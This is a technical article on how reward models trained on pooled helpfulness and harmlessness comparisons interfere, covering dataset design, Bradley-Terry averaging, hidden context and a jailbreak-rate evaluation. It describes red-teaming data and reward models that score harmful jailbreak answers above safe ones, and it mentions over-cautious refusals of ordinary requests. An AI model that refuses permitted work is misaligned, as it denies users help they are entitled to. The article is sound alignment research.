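# Measuring interference between helpfulness and harmlessness objectives learned from the same comparison data

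## The two kinds of comparisons and what interference between them means

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer instead of text. Developers train it to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. They mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well.

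A comparison pair consists of one prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer a person preferred. Developers want chatbots to be both helpful and harmless, so they collect some pairs judged for helpfulness and others judged for harmlessness, and often train one model on both. The two judgements can conflict. Refusals are almost always safe but almost never useful, so a model that learns to prefer them from the harmlessness pairs may give good answers in the helpfulness pairs lower scores. Researchers have looked for this interference in labels, accuracy, training computations and the internals of trained networks, but they have not always meant the same thing by it.

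### From a comparison to a score

The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the answer the person actually preferred, averaged over all the pairs:

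loss = −log P(preferred answer over the other answer)

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that A is preferred is 73%. If the label favours A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap with a pull of 0.27 (one minus the predicted probability of the preferred answer). If the label favours B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a pull of 0.73, which is stronger because the prediction was worse.

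The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so the loss doesn't determine how a score on one prompt should compare with a score on another. The formula also contains nothing about help or harm. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, apply the same loss to helpfulness pairs, to harmlessness pairs and to the two together, and get three different reward models. A "helpfulness model" is one only because of the pairs it was trained on, so how people made those pairs matters a good deal.

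### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

The most widely used source of both kinds of pairs is HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic began collecting before 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At every turn, the worker chose between two answers, and the conversation continued from the chosen one.

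For the helpfulness data, workers made ordinary requests (questions, editing, plans, decisions) and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they did red-teaming, which means attacking a system to expose its faults. They tried to get help with something like a bank robbery, or to draw out toxic language, and chose the *more harmful* answer. In training, the other answer counts as the better one. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It dropped comparisons with the weakest reported preference and weighted the rest equally.

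The data came in three tranches, each with better chatbots on the other end of the conversation.

| Tranche | Where the answers came from | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to behave as if it had a helpful, honest and harmless example dialogue in its prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Several samples per turn, usually 16, filtered by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
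| Online | Chatbots trained with RLHF and updated roughly every week | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

About 95% of the harmlessness pairs contain answers from the earliest and weakest chatbot, compared with 37% of the helpfulness pairs.

Bai and colleagues note that choosing the more harmful answer also tended to make red-teaming conversations worse as they went on, while helpfulness conversations tended to improve. The harmlessness pairs therefore contain many examples of what to avoid and few of a good reply to a dangerous request, such as one that explains the danger and tries to talk the person out of it. The team recommended that others have workers choose the better answer instead. In early trials, however, workers found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply, and made mistakes.

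The labels are also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) later audited the dataset's quality.

### Two labels on the same pair

HH-RLHF is prompt-split data, in which each pair of answers is labelled for either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the two criteria come with different prompts. For example, two answers to a prompt about robbing a bank were compared for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. A group at Peking University instead collected dual-labelled data, in which people judge the same two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

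*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the prompt "How to become a serial killer". Answer A refuses and mentions the legal consequences. Answer B does what the user asked, and is more complete and better organised. The helpfulness label favours B and the harmlessness label favours A. Each answer also gets its own safety label, safe for A and unsafe for B. The paper uses these safety labels alongside the comparisons to train a separate cost model that scores harm.

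*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first large dataset of this kind. Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, wrote several answers to each of a set of red-team questions. Annotators checked every question and answer against 14 categories of harm, and called an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, which produced 361,903 pairs with a separate label for each criterion. The harmlessness ranking had to place safe answers above unsafe ones, but the helpfulness ranking did not depend on the safety check, so under the guidelines a detailed recipe for methamphetamine counts as both helpful and extremely harmful.

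*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later, more varied related dataset. It reports 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 preference records, with 19 harm categories and three severity levels. Language models generated most of the prompts, one harm category at a time, and people and AI annotated the data jointly. The dataset also includes overall verdicts, for which annotators weighed help against harm themselves.

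In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues found that raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, but only 61.65% for a single overall preference. This makes sense because a single preference forces each rater to decide privately how to trade one criterion off against the other. The advantage is not large, though, and it does not hold across datasets. In BeaverTails, agreement on the separate labels was 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, about the same as for the single preference in Safe RLHF.

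Part of the opposition between the two labels comes from the instructions given to raters. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to multimodal models, tells raters to ignore ethics and safety when they judge helpfulness, and to give a bare refusal a helpfulness score of 0. A bare refusal to a dangerous question therefore gets the lowest possible score for helpfulness and a good score for harmlessness. This deliberately keeps the two criteria separate, but it also makes "helpful" narrower than the everyday word, which usually takes harm into account.

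### How often the labels disagree

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that helpfulness and harmlessness labels favoured different answers on 53.83% of pairs. They call the dataset BeaverTails-10K, but the file they used is the 10,000-pair release of PKU-SafeRLHF. They found less conflict in HelpSteer, a dataset of general requests with ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. At least two of the labels conflicted on 11.86% of pairs when they compared three qualities, and on 17.94% when they compared five.

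Two unrelated labels would disagree on 50% of pairs, so a disagreement rate of 53.83% describes criteria that are nearly unrelated, with a slight lean towards opposition. Li and colleagues take this rate as a sign of strong conflict, but the 50% baseline makes it a weaker sign than it appears. It is still high compared with the low rates in HelpSteer, where the qualities mostly rise and fall together.

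Random labelling mistakes probably hide some of the opposition, because they push any disagreement rate towards 50%. A rough correction puts the underlying disagreement at about 61%, assuming that each label is one person's vote, that mistakes are independent, and that the agreement rates from Safe RLHF apply. These assumptions are generous, partly because the same annotator often gives both rankings and may carry a mistake from one to the other.

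The labels are also relative, which changes what a disagreement means. Many harmlessness labels record only which of two bad answers is less bad. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and found that 82.2% of the answers marked as safer were still unsafe. In 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the *rejected* answers were safe, and some had lost only because they were less helpful. Pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser made up 16.0% of the PKU-SafeRLHF sample and 8.0% of the HH-RLHF sample, so the serial-killer example, in which one answer refuses and the other complies, is not typical.

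Reward models give estimates of how often the two objectives conflict that are well above the rate in the human labels. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) took answers from a chatbot not yet trained on either objective and scored them with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The two models put a pair of answers in the same order only 26.0% of the time on HH-RLHF prompts and 26.1% on BeaverTails prompts, so they reversed each other on roughly three pairs in four. The share of pairs in the same order, called the rank agreement, would be 50% by chance.

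The shortfall can't all be attributed to conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The same test also found below-chance rank agreement between helpfulness and humour, which have no obvious conflict, at 38.3% on HH-RLHF and 35.6% on BeaverTails. Length or tone could produce this pattern if the two models respond to it in opposite ways.

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also used reward models as judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, 50 to 60% of the pairs in its training runs were in conflict. Its method picks the pairs it expects to teach the chatbot most, which favours conflicting ones, so the similarity to the human figure does not confirm that figure. This kind of selection can make a large difference. On HelpSteer, the paper found conflicts in 58 to 80% of pairs, while Li and colleagues counted 17.94% across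 the same five qualities. A disagreement rate depends on the answers, judges and selection rules used, so it makes little sense to quote one as a fact about helpfulness and harmlessness in general.

A high conflict rate also doesn't predict how much harm training will do. Li and colleagues built training sets of equal size with conflicts in 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs, and results on both objectives fell as the share rose. With one of their methods, which trains a separate chatbot for each objective and then averages the weights, the 90% set left the chatbots little better than before training. Vu and colleagues found that removing the conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset they tried. Both results could be right, though they appear opposite, because the experiments differed. Vu and colleagues chose conflicting pairs for their expected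 value and combined the objectives with a technique designed for conflicting updates, while Li and colleagues varied the share directly and used simpler ways of combining. Removing conflicts had a drawback in Li and colleagues' experiments too, since the resulting chatbots covered a narrower range of trade-offs.

### The prompts change along with the objective

Most measurements of interference use HH-RLHF or a similar dataset. The design of these datasets makes it hard to isolate the effect of the criterion annotators used. Suppose a researcher trains one model on the helpfulness pairs and another on the harmlessness pairs, and finds that they differ sharply. Both the criterion and the prompts differ between the two sets. A model trained on requests for recipes and a model trained on requests for weapons would probably differ even if annotators had judged both sets on the same criterion.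 In HH-RLHF, the chatbots that wrote the answers differ too, as does the direction in which the conversations drift.

Statisticians call this an identification problem, because we cannot tell from the data which of several causes produced the result. Listing which labels exist for which prompts shows which ones are missing.

| | Ordinary requests | Prompts that invite harm |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF |
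| Harmlessness labels | Largely missing | HH-RLHF, BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF |

HH-RLHF collects helpfulness labels on ordinary requests and harmlessness labels on red-team prompts, so moving from one set to the other changes both the criterion and the prompts. Dual-labelled data applies both criteria to the same answers to safety-related prompts, which lets a researcher change the criterion alone. But it cannot show how the two criteria interact on ordinary requests, where an over-cautious model does most of its damage. Safe RLHF did include some prompts unrelated to safety, but its first round drew mainly on safety datasets. A useful control would change only the prompts, for instance by comparing helpfulness labels on ordinary requests with helpfulness labels on red-team questions. If those two sets also seem to conflict, the difference in prompts explains some of the apparent interference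 between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Prompt-split labels need not contradict one another, so a single reward model could in principle satisfy both halves of HH-RLHF by scoring full answers highly when the request is innocent and refusals highly when it is not. But it could not satisfy both labels on the serial-killer pair, because a model that gives each answer one score cannot rank A above B and B above A.

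### Disagreement, interference and leakage

It helps to keep three words apart.

*Disagreement* occurs when people who judge a pair of answers for helpfulness favour one, people who judge it for harmlessness favour the other, and both groups apply their criterion correctly. It is a difference in preferences that exists before anyone trains a model.

*Interference* is a drop in performance on one objective caused by training the same parameters on the other. Measuring it requires a comparison with a model that did not have the extra training. Suppose a reward model trained only on helpfulness pairs ranks 70% of new helpfulness pairs correctly, and a pooled model, trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, ranks 65% correctly. If nothing else changed, the five-point drop is interference.

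*Leakage* means that a model's score for one objective depends on features that belong to the other objective, or to neither. For example, a harmlessness model has leakage if it lowers its score whenever an answer gets longer, regardless of content. This can occur even if the model was never trained on helpfulness labels.

Disagreement, interference and leakage can each occur without the others. If two separate models each reproduce their own labels perfectly on pairs where the labels disagree, there is disagreement without interference. Interference can occur without disagreement when a pooled model loses accuracy on prompt-split data in which no pair has contradictory labels. Training two separate models rules out interference between them by construction but doesn't stop either one from leaking, and much of the case for separate models depends on this distinction.

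The measurements sit at different levels, and each bears on different parts of this distinction.

**Labels.** Counting the pairs with opposite labels measures disagreement and nothing else. It requires dual-labelled data but no training.

**Accuracy** is the most direct test of interference. Tanwar and Atanasova trained helpful, harmless and mixed reward models on HH-RLHF with six network designs and three random seeds each, 54 models in all, and compared them on the same outside tests. *Hummer* (2024) proposes a different measure, alignment dimension conflict. It trains copies of a reward model further, each on one objective, and adds up the losses on all the others. The final figure is a second moment, an average of squares, so large losses weigh heavily. This measures how much performance a model loses on the other objectives when it is trained further on one alone. A model trained on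 both kinds of pairs throughout may lose much less.

**Gradients.** A gradient is the list of changes that training on an objective would make to a model's parameters at a given step. The gradient cosine compares the directions of two gradients: 1 means that they are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are exactly opposed. Vu and colleagues show that every objective's gradient on a pair lies along one line, and that only its sign and size depend on the label, so the cosine on a single pair with two labels is either 1 or −1. Any value in between must come from averaging over many pairs, which in prompt-split data have different prompts. They work with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot itself on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the same algebra applies to reward models. In the earlier example, with a gap of 1, opposite labels produce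 changes in opposite directions, with pulls of 0.27 and 0.73. The sizes usually differ in this way, and the two gradients cancel only when the two scores are equal, so Li and colleagues are not quite right that the two losses are exact negatives of each other.

Researchers can look for interference inside the network by finding the neurons that matter most to each objective and checking whether they are the same, or by comparing how training on each objective changed the weights. Overlap alone proves little, because any two language tasks use some of the same parts of the network. To show interference, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching off the shared neurons and checking which objective the model gets worse at.

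Measurements based on scores include rank agreement and tests that change one feature of an answer, such as its length or an apology at the start, and measure how the score changes. Low rank agreement can come from real disagreement between the criteria or from leakage in either model. The single-feature tests can distinguish these causes if the substance of the answer stays fixed.

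## What a single score learns from pooled comparisons

When helpfulness and harmlessness labels contradict each other on the same pair, a pooled model can at best fit an average of the two preferences.

### The score gap settles at an average

Take a pair like the serial-killer example, in which answer A refuses and answer B complies, and suppose that many people label it. People judging helpfulness prefer B with probability 0.9. People judging harmlessness prefer A with probability 0.9, so they prefer B with probability 0.1. If a share w of the labels comes from the helpfulness judges, the share of all labels that favour B is

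p = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w)

Write g for the score gap r(B) − r(A), and σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) for the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula then gives to B. The average loss over all the labels is

loss(g) = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this curve is σ(g) − p. The loss reaches its minimum where the slope is zero, which means σ(g) = p, so the best gap is

g = ln(p / (1 − p))

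| Labels in the training data | Share favouring B | Best score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.90 | ln 9, about 2.2 |
| 70% helpfulness, 30% harmlessness | 0.66 | ln(0.66/0.34), about 0.66 |
| 50% of each | 0.50 | 0 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.10 | about −2.2 |

When each group of judges supplies half of the comparisons, the two answers get the same score, even though the groups clearly prefer different answers. The scores would also be equal if every judge had chosen at random.

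Accuracy can fail to reveal interference, as the 70:30 pool shows. The pooled model still ranks B above A, so it agrees with 90% of the helpfulness labels, the same as a model trained on helpfulness alone. But the gap between the scores of A and B is 70% smaller, and reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so the chatbot gets a much weaker signal to prefer B. Accuracy falls only on the harmlessness labels, from 90% to 10%.

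The model averages probabilities, which is different from averaging scores. Weighting the two single-objective gaps 70:30 would give 0.88 instead of 0.66.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general result. The Bradley–Terry loss has one part that no score can change and another that measures how far the model's preference probabilities are from the observed ones. This second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. Minimizing the loss therefore means finding scores that reproduce all the observed probabilities or, if none do, scores that come as close as possible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) starts from the same kind of average, but over annotators with different tastes instead of over criteria.

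Pooling can make an exact fit impossible even when each criterion obeys the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a third answer, C, is more helpful and more harmful than B by the same margins that B is than A. In a 70:30 pool, annotators prefer B to A in 66% of comparisons and C to B in 66%. Matching both percentages requires a gap of about 1.33 between the scores of C and A, which implies that annotators prefer C to A in 79% of comparisons. They do so in only 70% of the pooled comparisons. No three scores match all three percentages, so the trained scores can only approximate them.

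### When pooling need not hurt

These averages arise because both labels land on the same pair. In prompt-split data they don't, and a very simple reward model shows why this matters. Let the score depend on two features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent:

score = a × (refusal) + b × (refusal to a harmful prompt)

With a = −2 and b = 4, a refusal of an ordinary request scores −2 and a full answer scores 0, so the model gives the full answer an 88% chance of winning. On a harmful prompt, a refusal scores −2 + 4 = 2 and a full answer scores 0, so the refusal has an 88% chance. The model ranks both the helpfulness pairs and the harmlessness pairs correctly, and fitting one set does not worsen its fit to the other.

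Without the second feature, the model has to give refusals the same score on every prompt. If 70% of the pairs are helpfulness pairs, and judges in each set follow the 88% probabilities above, the best value of a is about −0.63. Full answers to ordinary requests then win with a probability of only 65%, and full answers to harmful prompts win just as often, although judges usually prefer refusals there. This interference occurs without any contradictory labels, because the model can't score refusals differently on ordinary and harmful prompts.

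Real reward models have far more than two features, and Bai and colleagues suggested that their pooled models "may essentially be learning to first classify the data" and then scoring it by whichever standard fits, which larger models seem to do better. The classification is not hard, as they showed by measuring how far a language model's internal representation of a prompt lay from its representations of typical helpfulness prompts. The best version of this measure, which used no red-team examples, placed a random red-team prompt further away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. Adding ten red-team examples raised the figure to 94% for their largest model.

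The model must also connect its recognition of a harmful prompt to what the answer says. Suppose the score had a third term, c, which was added whenever the prompt was harmful, whatever the answer said. Both answers in a pair would receive c, so it would cancel out of the difference between their scores, and the loss would be the same with or without it.

Only a term like b, which combines a property of the prompt with a property of the answer, can change which answer wins. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make the same point about reward models in general and argue that prompt features rarely act additively. Their example is that the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. Because terms that depend only on the prompt cancel, a lower average score on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones is not by itself evidence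 that the model has learned anything about harm.

No feature of the text lets the model fit both labels when a pair has opposite labels, because the text is the same under both. The model would need either the judge's criterion as an input or two outputs.

Even where sorting the prompts works, it may teach a model little about how to apply either criterion to the other kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on HH-RLHF, using GPT-3.5 to label the combinations that the dataset lacks. They gave each reward model the criterion to apply, and varied how often it matched the type of prompt in 30,000 training pairs. They tested three reward model designs, all small networks on top of a fixed language model, Llama-3-8B.

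When the criterion always matched the prompt type in training, as it does in HH-RLHF, the three designs got 64.1 to 68.4% of matching test pairs right, but only 53.5 to 54.9% of mismatched ones, such as helpfulness judgements on red-team prompts. When criteria and prompt types were paired at random, accuracy on mismatched pairs rose to between 60.0 and 63.7%. Some of the low accuracy on mismatched pairs may come from the change of labeller, since people had labelled the matching pairs and GPT-3.5 the mismatched ones. Averaging across the criteria can't explain it, because the models were given the criterion.

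One of the designs discouraged the shared part of the network from encoding the criterion. When 10% of the training pairs were mismatched, this design scored 58.9% on mismatched test pairs, compared with 55.9% for the simplest design. It did not help when none of the training pairs were mismatched.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's label but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, a passing mood, or the criterion the annotator was told to apply.

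In their notation, u(a, z) is the value of answer a in context z, where z might be "judging helpfulness" or "judging harmlessness". A person in context z picks the answer with the higher value. The reward model sees only how often a beats b across all contexts, which they write p(a, b). They prove that training with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule:

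Borda count of a = the average of p(a, b) over all the answers b

The proof assumes that every pair of answers appears equally often in the data. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to learn any score, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states.

With two answers, the Borda count gives the same order as the simple average. With three or more, it can rank one answer above another that a majority prefers. Suppose a harmful prompt has three possible answers: a full answer, a careful refusal that explains the danger, and a curt refusal. Helpfulness judges supply 60% of the labels and rank the answers in that order. Harmlessness judges supply the other 40% and put the careful refusal first, the curt refusal second and the full answer last.

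| Answer | Beats the full answer | Beats the careful refusal | Beats the curt refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Careful refusal | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
| Curt refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

(The Borda counts include each answer's comparison with itself, which counts as 50%.)

Most labels favour the full answer in both of its comparisons, but the careful refusal gets the highest score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these percentages gives the careful refusal a 58% chance against the full answer, although only 40% of the labels favour it. Without the curt refusal in the data, the full answer would score highest. An answer's pooled score depends on which other answers people compared it with and on the weight of each criterion. HH-RLHF usually offers two answers at each turn, so this effect can arise there only because the model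 treats answers to different prompts as similar.

The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick the majority's choice among the known faults of Borda-like rules. It also notes that the loss alone, without any explicit safety training, can make a chatbot feel like "the safe average." Siththaranjan and colleagues add that judges can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, the helpfulness judges could make their preferred response win by falsely ranking the careful refusal last.

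Pooling preserves some orderings. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if one answer ranks above another in every context, it also gets the higher pooled score. Both groups of judges prefer the careful refusal to the curt one, so the careful refusal scores higher after pooling.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly a judge prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two situations in which one answer is always worth 0. In the first, the other answer is worth 3 to half the judges and −1 to the rest, so it is better on average. In the second, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so it is worse on average. Both situations produce 50:50 labels, so no method can tell them apart from comparisons alone. This is a serious limitation for safety, because a loss can count the same for a mildly rude answer as for a usable bomb recipe.

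### Giving each answer a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) as a way to detect hidden context. A DPL model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each answer. The distribution should be wide for an answer that is good by one criterion and bad by another.

They built two versions. One outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which define a bell curve. If a judge preferred a to b, its loss is

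−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ turns the result into the probability that a random score for a exceeds a random score for b. The other version, called categorical, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores and can represent a distribution with two peaks.

To summarise a whole dataset, they use a quantity called r-squared:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each answer's distribution)

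The first variance measures how much answers differ from one another, and the second measures how uncertain the score of a typical answer is. If the two are equal, r² is 0.5. An r² near 1 means the text of the prompt and answer accounts for almost all the variation in scores, while a low r² suggests that something outside the text matters.

The distributions can also be used to choose answers cautiously, by scoring each answer at the 1st percentile of its distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, this is about μ − 2.33s. An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −1.33, while one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores −0.20, so the second is chosen even though its mean is lower.

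### The results on HH-RLHF

The main test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected 187 pairs of answers that ChatGPT and Claude gave to such prompts, with one safe and one harmful answer in each pair. Their jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the harmful answer higher. They trained the reward models from Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about the failure rates of current systems.

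| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, bell curve, bottom 1% | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, categorical, bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

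For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. The categorical version gave lower values in the same order: 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

The pooled model falls about midway between the two single-objective models on jailbreaks, as averaging would suggest. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that training one reward model on two competing objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. But an appendix to the paper reports that when they first trained on the original labels, the pooled models scored responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to ordinary prompts by helpfulness, which is the two-feature solution. To expose the conflict, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer indicated which criterion applied. The results for the pooled labels therefore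 describe a version of HH-RLHF altered to hide the context, which the prompt largely reveals in the original.

The drop in helpfulness accuracy from 72.6% to 68.2% may reflect less training on each helpfulness pair as well as interference from the added harmlessness data. To keep the number of training steps equal, the single-objective models were trained on their data twice, while the pooled model was trained on the combined data once.

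DPL reduced jailbreaks only when it scored responses by the bottom 1%. Both versions did worse than the standard pooled model when judged by their means. With bottom-1% scoring, helpfulness accuracy stayed within about two points of the standard pooled model's 68.2%.

The fall in r² is harder to interpret. Relabelling added both a second criterion and a second kind of labeller. When GPT-3.5 applied the original annotators' criterion, it agreed with them on only 63% of pairs, so some of the extra variation may be noise or a difference in style. Also, because prompt-only terms cancel, raising every mean score on one prompt by the same amount leaves the bell-curve loss unchanged but changes the variance of the means across prompts. If r² uses the variance across many prompts, it depends partly on offsets that the training data don't determine.

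### Later work on hidden context

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a limit on what can be learned from anonymous labels that force a choice between two answers. A 50:50 split on a pair could mean that every judge is unsure and answers at random, that half the judges firmly prefer each answer, or that nobody has a preference but all had to pick. The labels look the same in all three cases. DPL can separate noise from lasting disagreement only by assuming a shape for the distributions and generalising from one answer to another.

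They propose asking the same person twice. In the 50:50 pool used earlier in this section, two labels from randomly chosen judges disagree 50% of the time. Two independent labels from one judge who keeps to the same criterion disagree only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The 32-point difference comes from lasting disagreement between judges, and it would be zero if every judge were just unsure. Letting judges abstain would reveal the third case.

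Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point to another gap in DPL: it gives each answer its own distribution of scores but doesn't record which scores belong together. A high score for one answer and a low score for another might both come from helpfulness judges, and DPL can't represent that. Their method, POPL, learns a collection of complete scoring functions without data on which criterion lies behind any label. It puts the comparisons in random order and discards the candidate functions that get the first one wrong, then those that get the second wrong, and so on until one candidate remains. If every remaining candidate gets a comparison wrong, they all stay in. Repeating this with new random orders favours different candidates, so functions that fit different groups of judges can survive.

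On the jailbreak test, using the average score from POPL's collection gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6%, and using the 10th percentile gave 15.0%. Helpfulness accuracy was about 66% in both cases. Even without a cautious rule, the average gave a lower jailbreak rate than the standard pooled model's 25.1%. The best DPL result was 13.4%, which differs from POPL's 15.0% by only three pairs out of 187, too few to rank the two methods.

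*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) checks a newer kind of distributional model against repeated human ratings, which gives more direct evidence than a fall in r². The model's predicted distributions had several peaks more often on examples where the raters disagreed more. This supports the idea that such models can detect real disagreement, though it doesn't identify the cause.

Another approach is to include the context, in this case the criterion for judging, in the reward model's input. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that receives a few example comparisons, all made by one criterion, along with the pair to judge. It uses the examples to estimate which answer someone applying that criterion would prefer. Such a model could favour B on the serial-killer pair after helpfulness examples and A after harmlessness examples.

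## Changing the ratio of helpful to harmless comparisons

If a model trained on pooled helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons can't distinguish ordinary requests from dangerous ones, its balance between the two objectives shifts with the ratio of those comparisons. A model that can distinguish them should perform well at almost any ratio. Varying the ratio is therefore a simple way to check whether pooling does damage, and Bai and colleagues did this with the HH-RLHF data.

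### Anthropic's mixing experiment

The team trained reward models on mixtures that ran from 100% helpfulness pairs to 100% harmlessness pairs in steps of 10 percentage points. Only 42,000 harmlessness pairs were available, so every mixture contained 42,000 pairs in total. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and each went through its data once. The team then measured accuracy on held-out pairs of each kind.

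Models trained on only one kind of pair scored far below 50% on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing relevant would get about half of the pairs right, so these models must have carried over a preference for the wrong responses, such as refusals. The effect doesn't appear in every setup. The harmlessness-only model of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 49.5% on helpfulness, which is about chance.

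Bai and colleagues take the below-chance scores as evidence that the two objectives are anti-correlated. The two-feature reward model from the previous section shows why these scores are weaker evidence of interference than they look. Harmlessness pairs contain only harmful prompts, where a refusal scores a + b. Matching judges who prefer refusals 88% of the time requires a + b = 2, but any split between a and b fits equally well. Training that starts from zero would divide the sum evenly, because the two features always occur together in these pairs. With a = b = 1, a refusal of an ordinary request scores 1 and a full answer scores 0. The model then ranks the refusal first on every ordinary request and agrees with only 12% of the helpfulness labels. Setting a = −2 and b = 4 would fit both sets of labels. A below-chance score shows how a model behaves on a kind of prompt it never trained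 on, and a model trained on both kinds of comparisons might still lose no accuracy on either.

For small models, the average of the two accuracies climbs gradually from either extreme to a peak in the middle of the range of mixtures. For large models, it climbs steeply near both extremes and is flatter in between, so they need relatively few examples of the rarer kind. This fits the idea that large models learn to sort the prompts. In the two-feature model, too, a modest number of ordinary requests is enough to separate a from b.

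Some of the slope in these curves must come from having fewer pairs of each kind. Bai and colleagues give a rough formula for models trained on helpfulness pairs alone:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × ln(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × ln(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters, D is the number of pairs, and ln is the natural logarithm (the paper has only "log"). Cutting the helpfulness pairs from 42,000 to 21,000 should lower accuracy by about one percentage point, and cutting them to 4,200 should lower it by about 3.5 points, even if nothing replaces them. The formula gives the same drop for every model size, so lack of data doesn't explain why small models are more sensitive to the mixture.

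### Weighting the harmlessness loss

Bai and colleagues also kept all the data and changed how much each kind of pair counted:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

They tried λ = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4 percentage points in the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5 points in the 52-billion-parameter model. (The paper describes the change once as a fall in accuracy and once as a rise in the error rate, which agree only if the figures are percentage points.)

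The average of the two accuracies was higher at λ = 2 or 3 than at λ = 1. The dataset at that stage had about 96,000 helpfulness pairs and 44,000 harmlessness pairs, so a λ of about 2.2, close to the best settings, would give the two kinds equal total weight.

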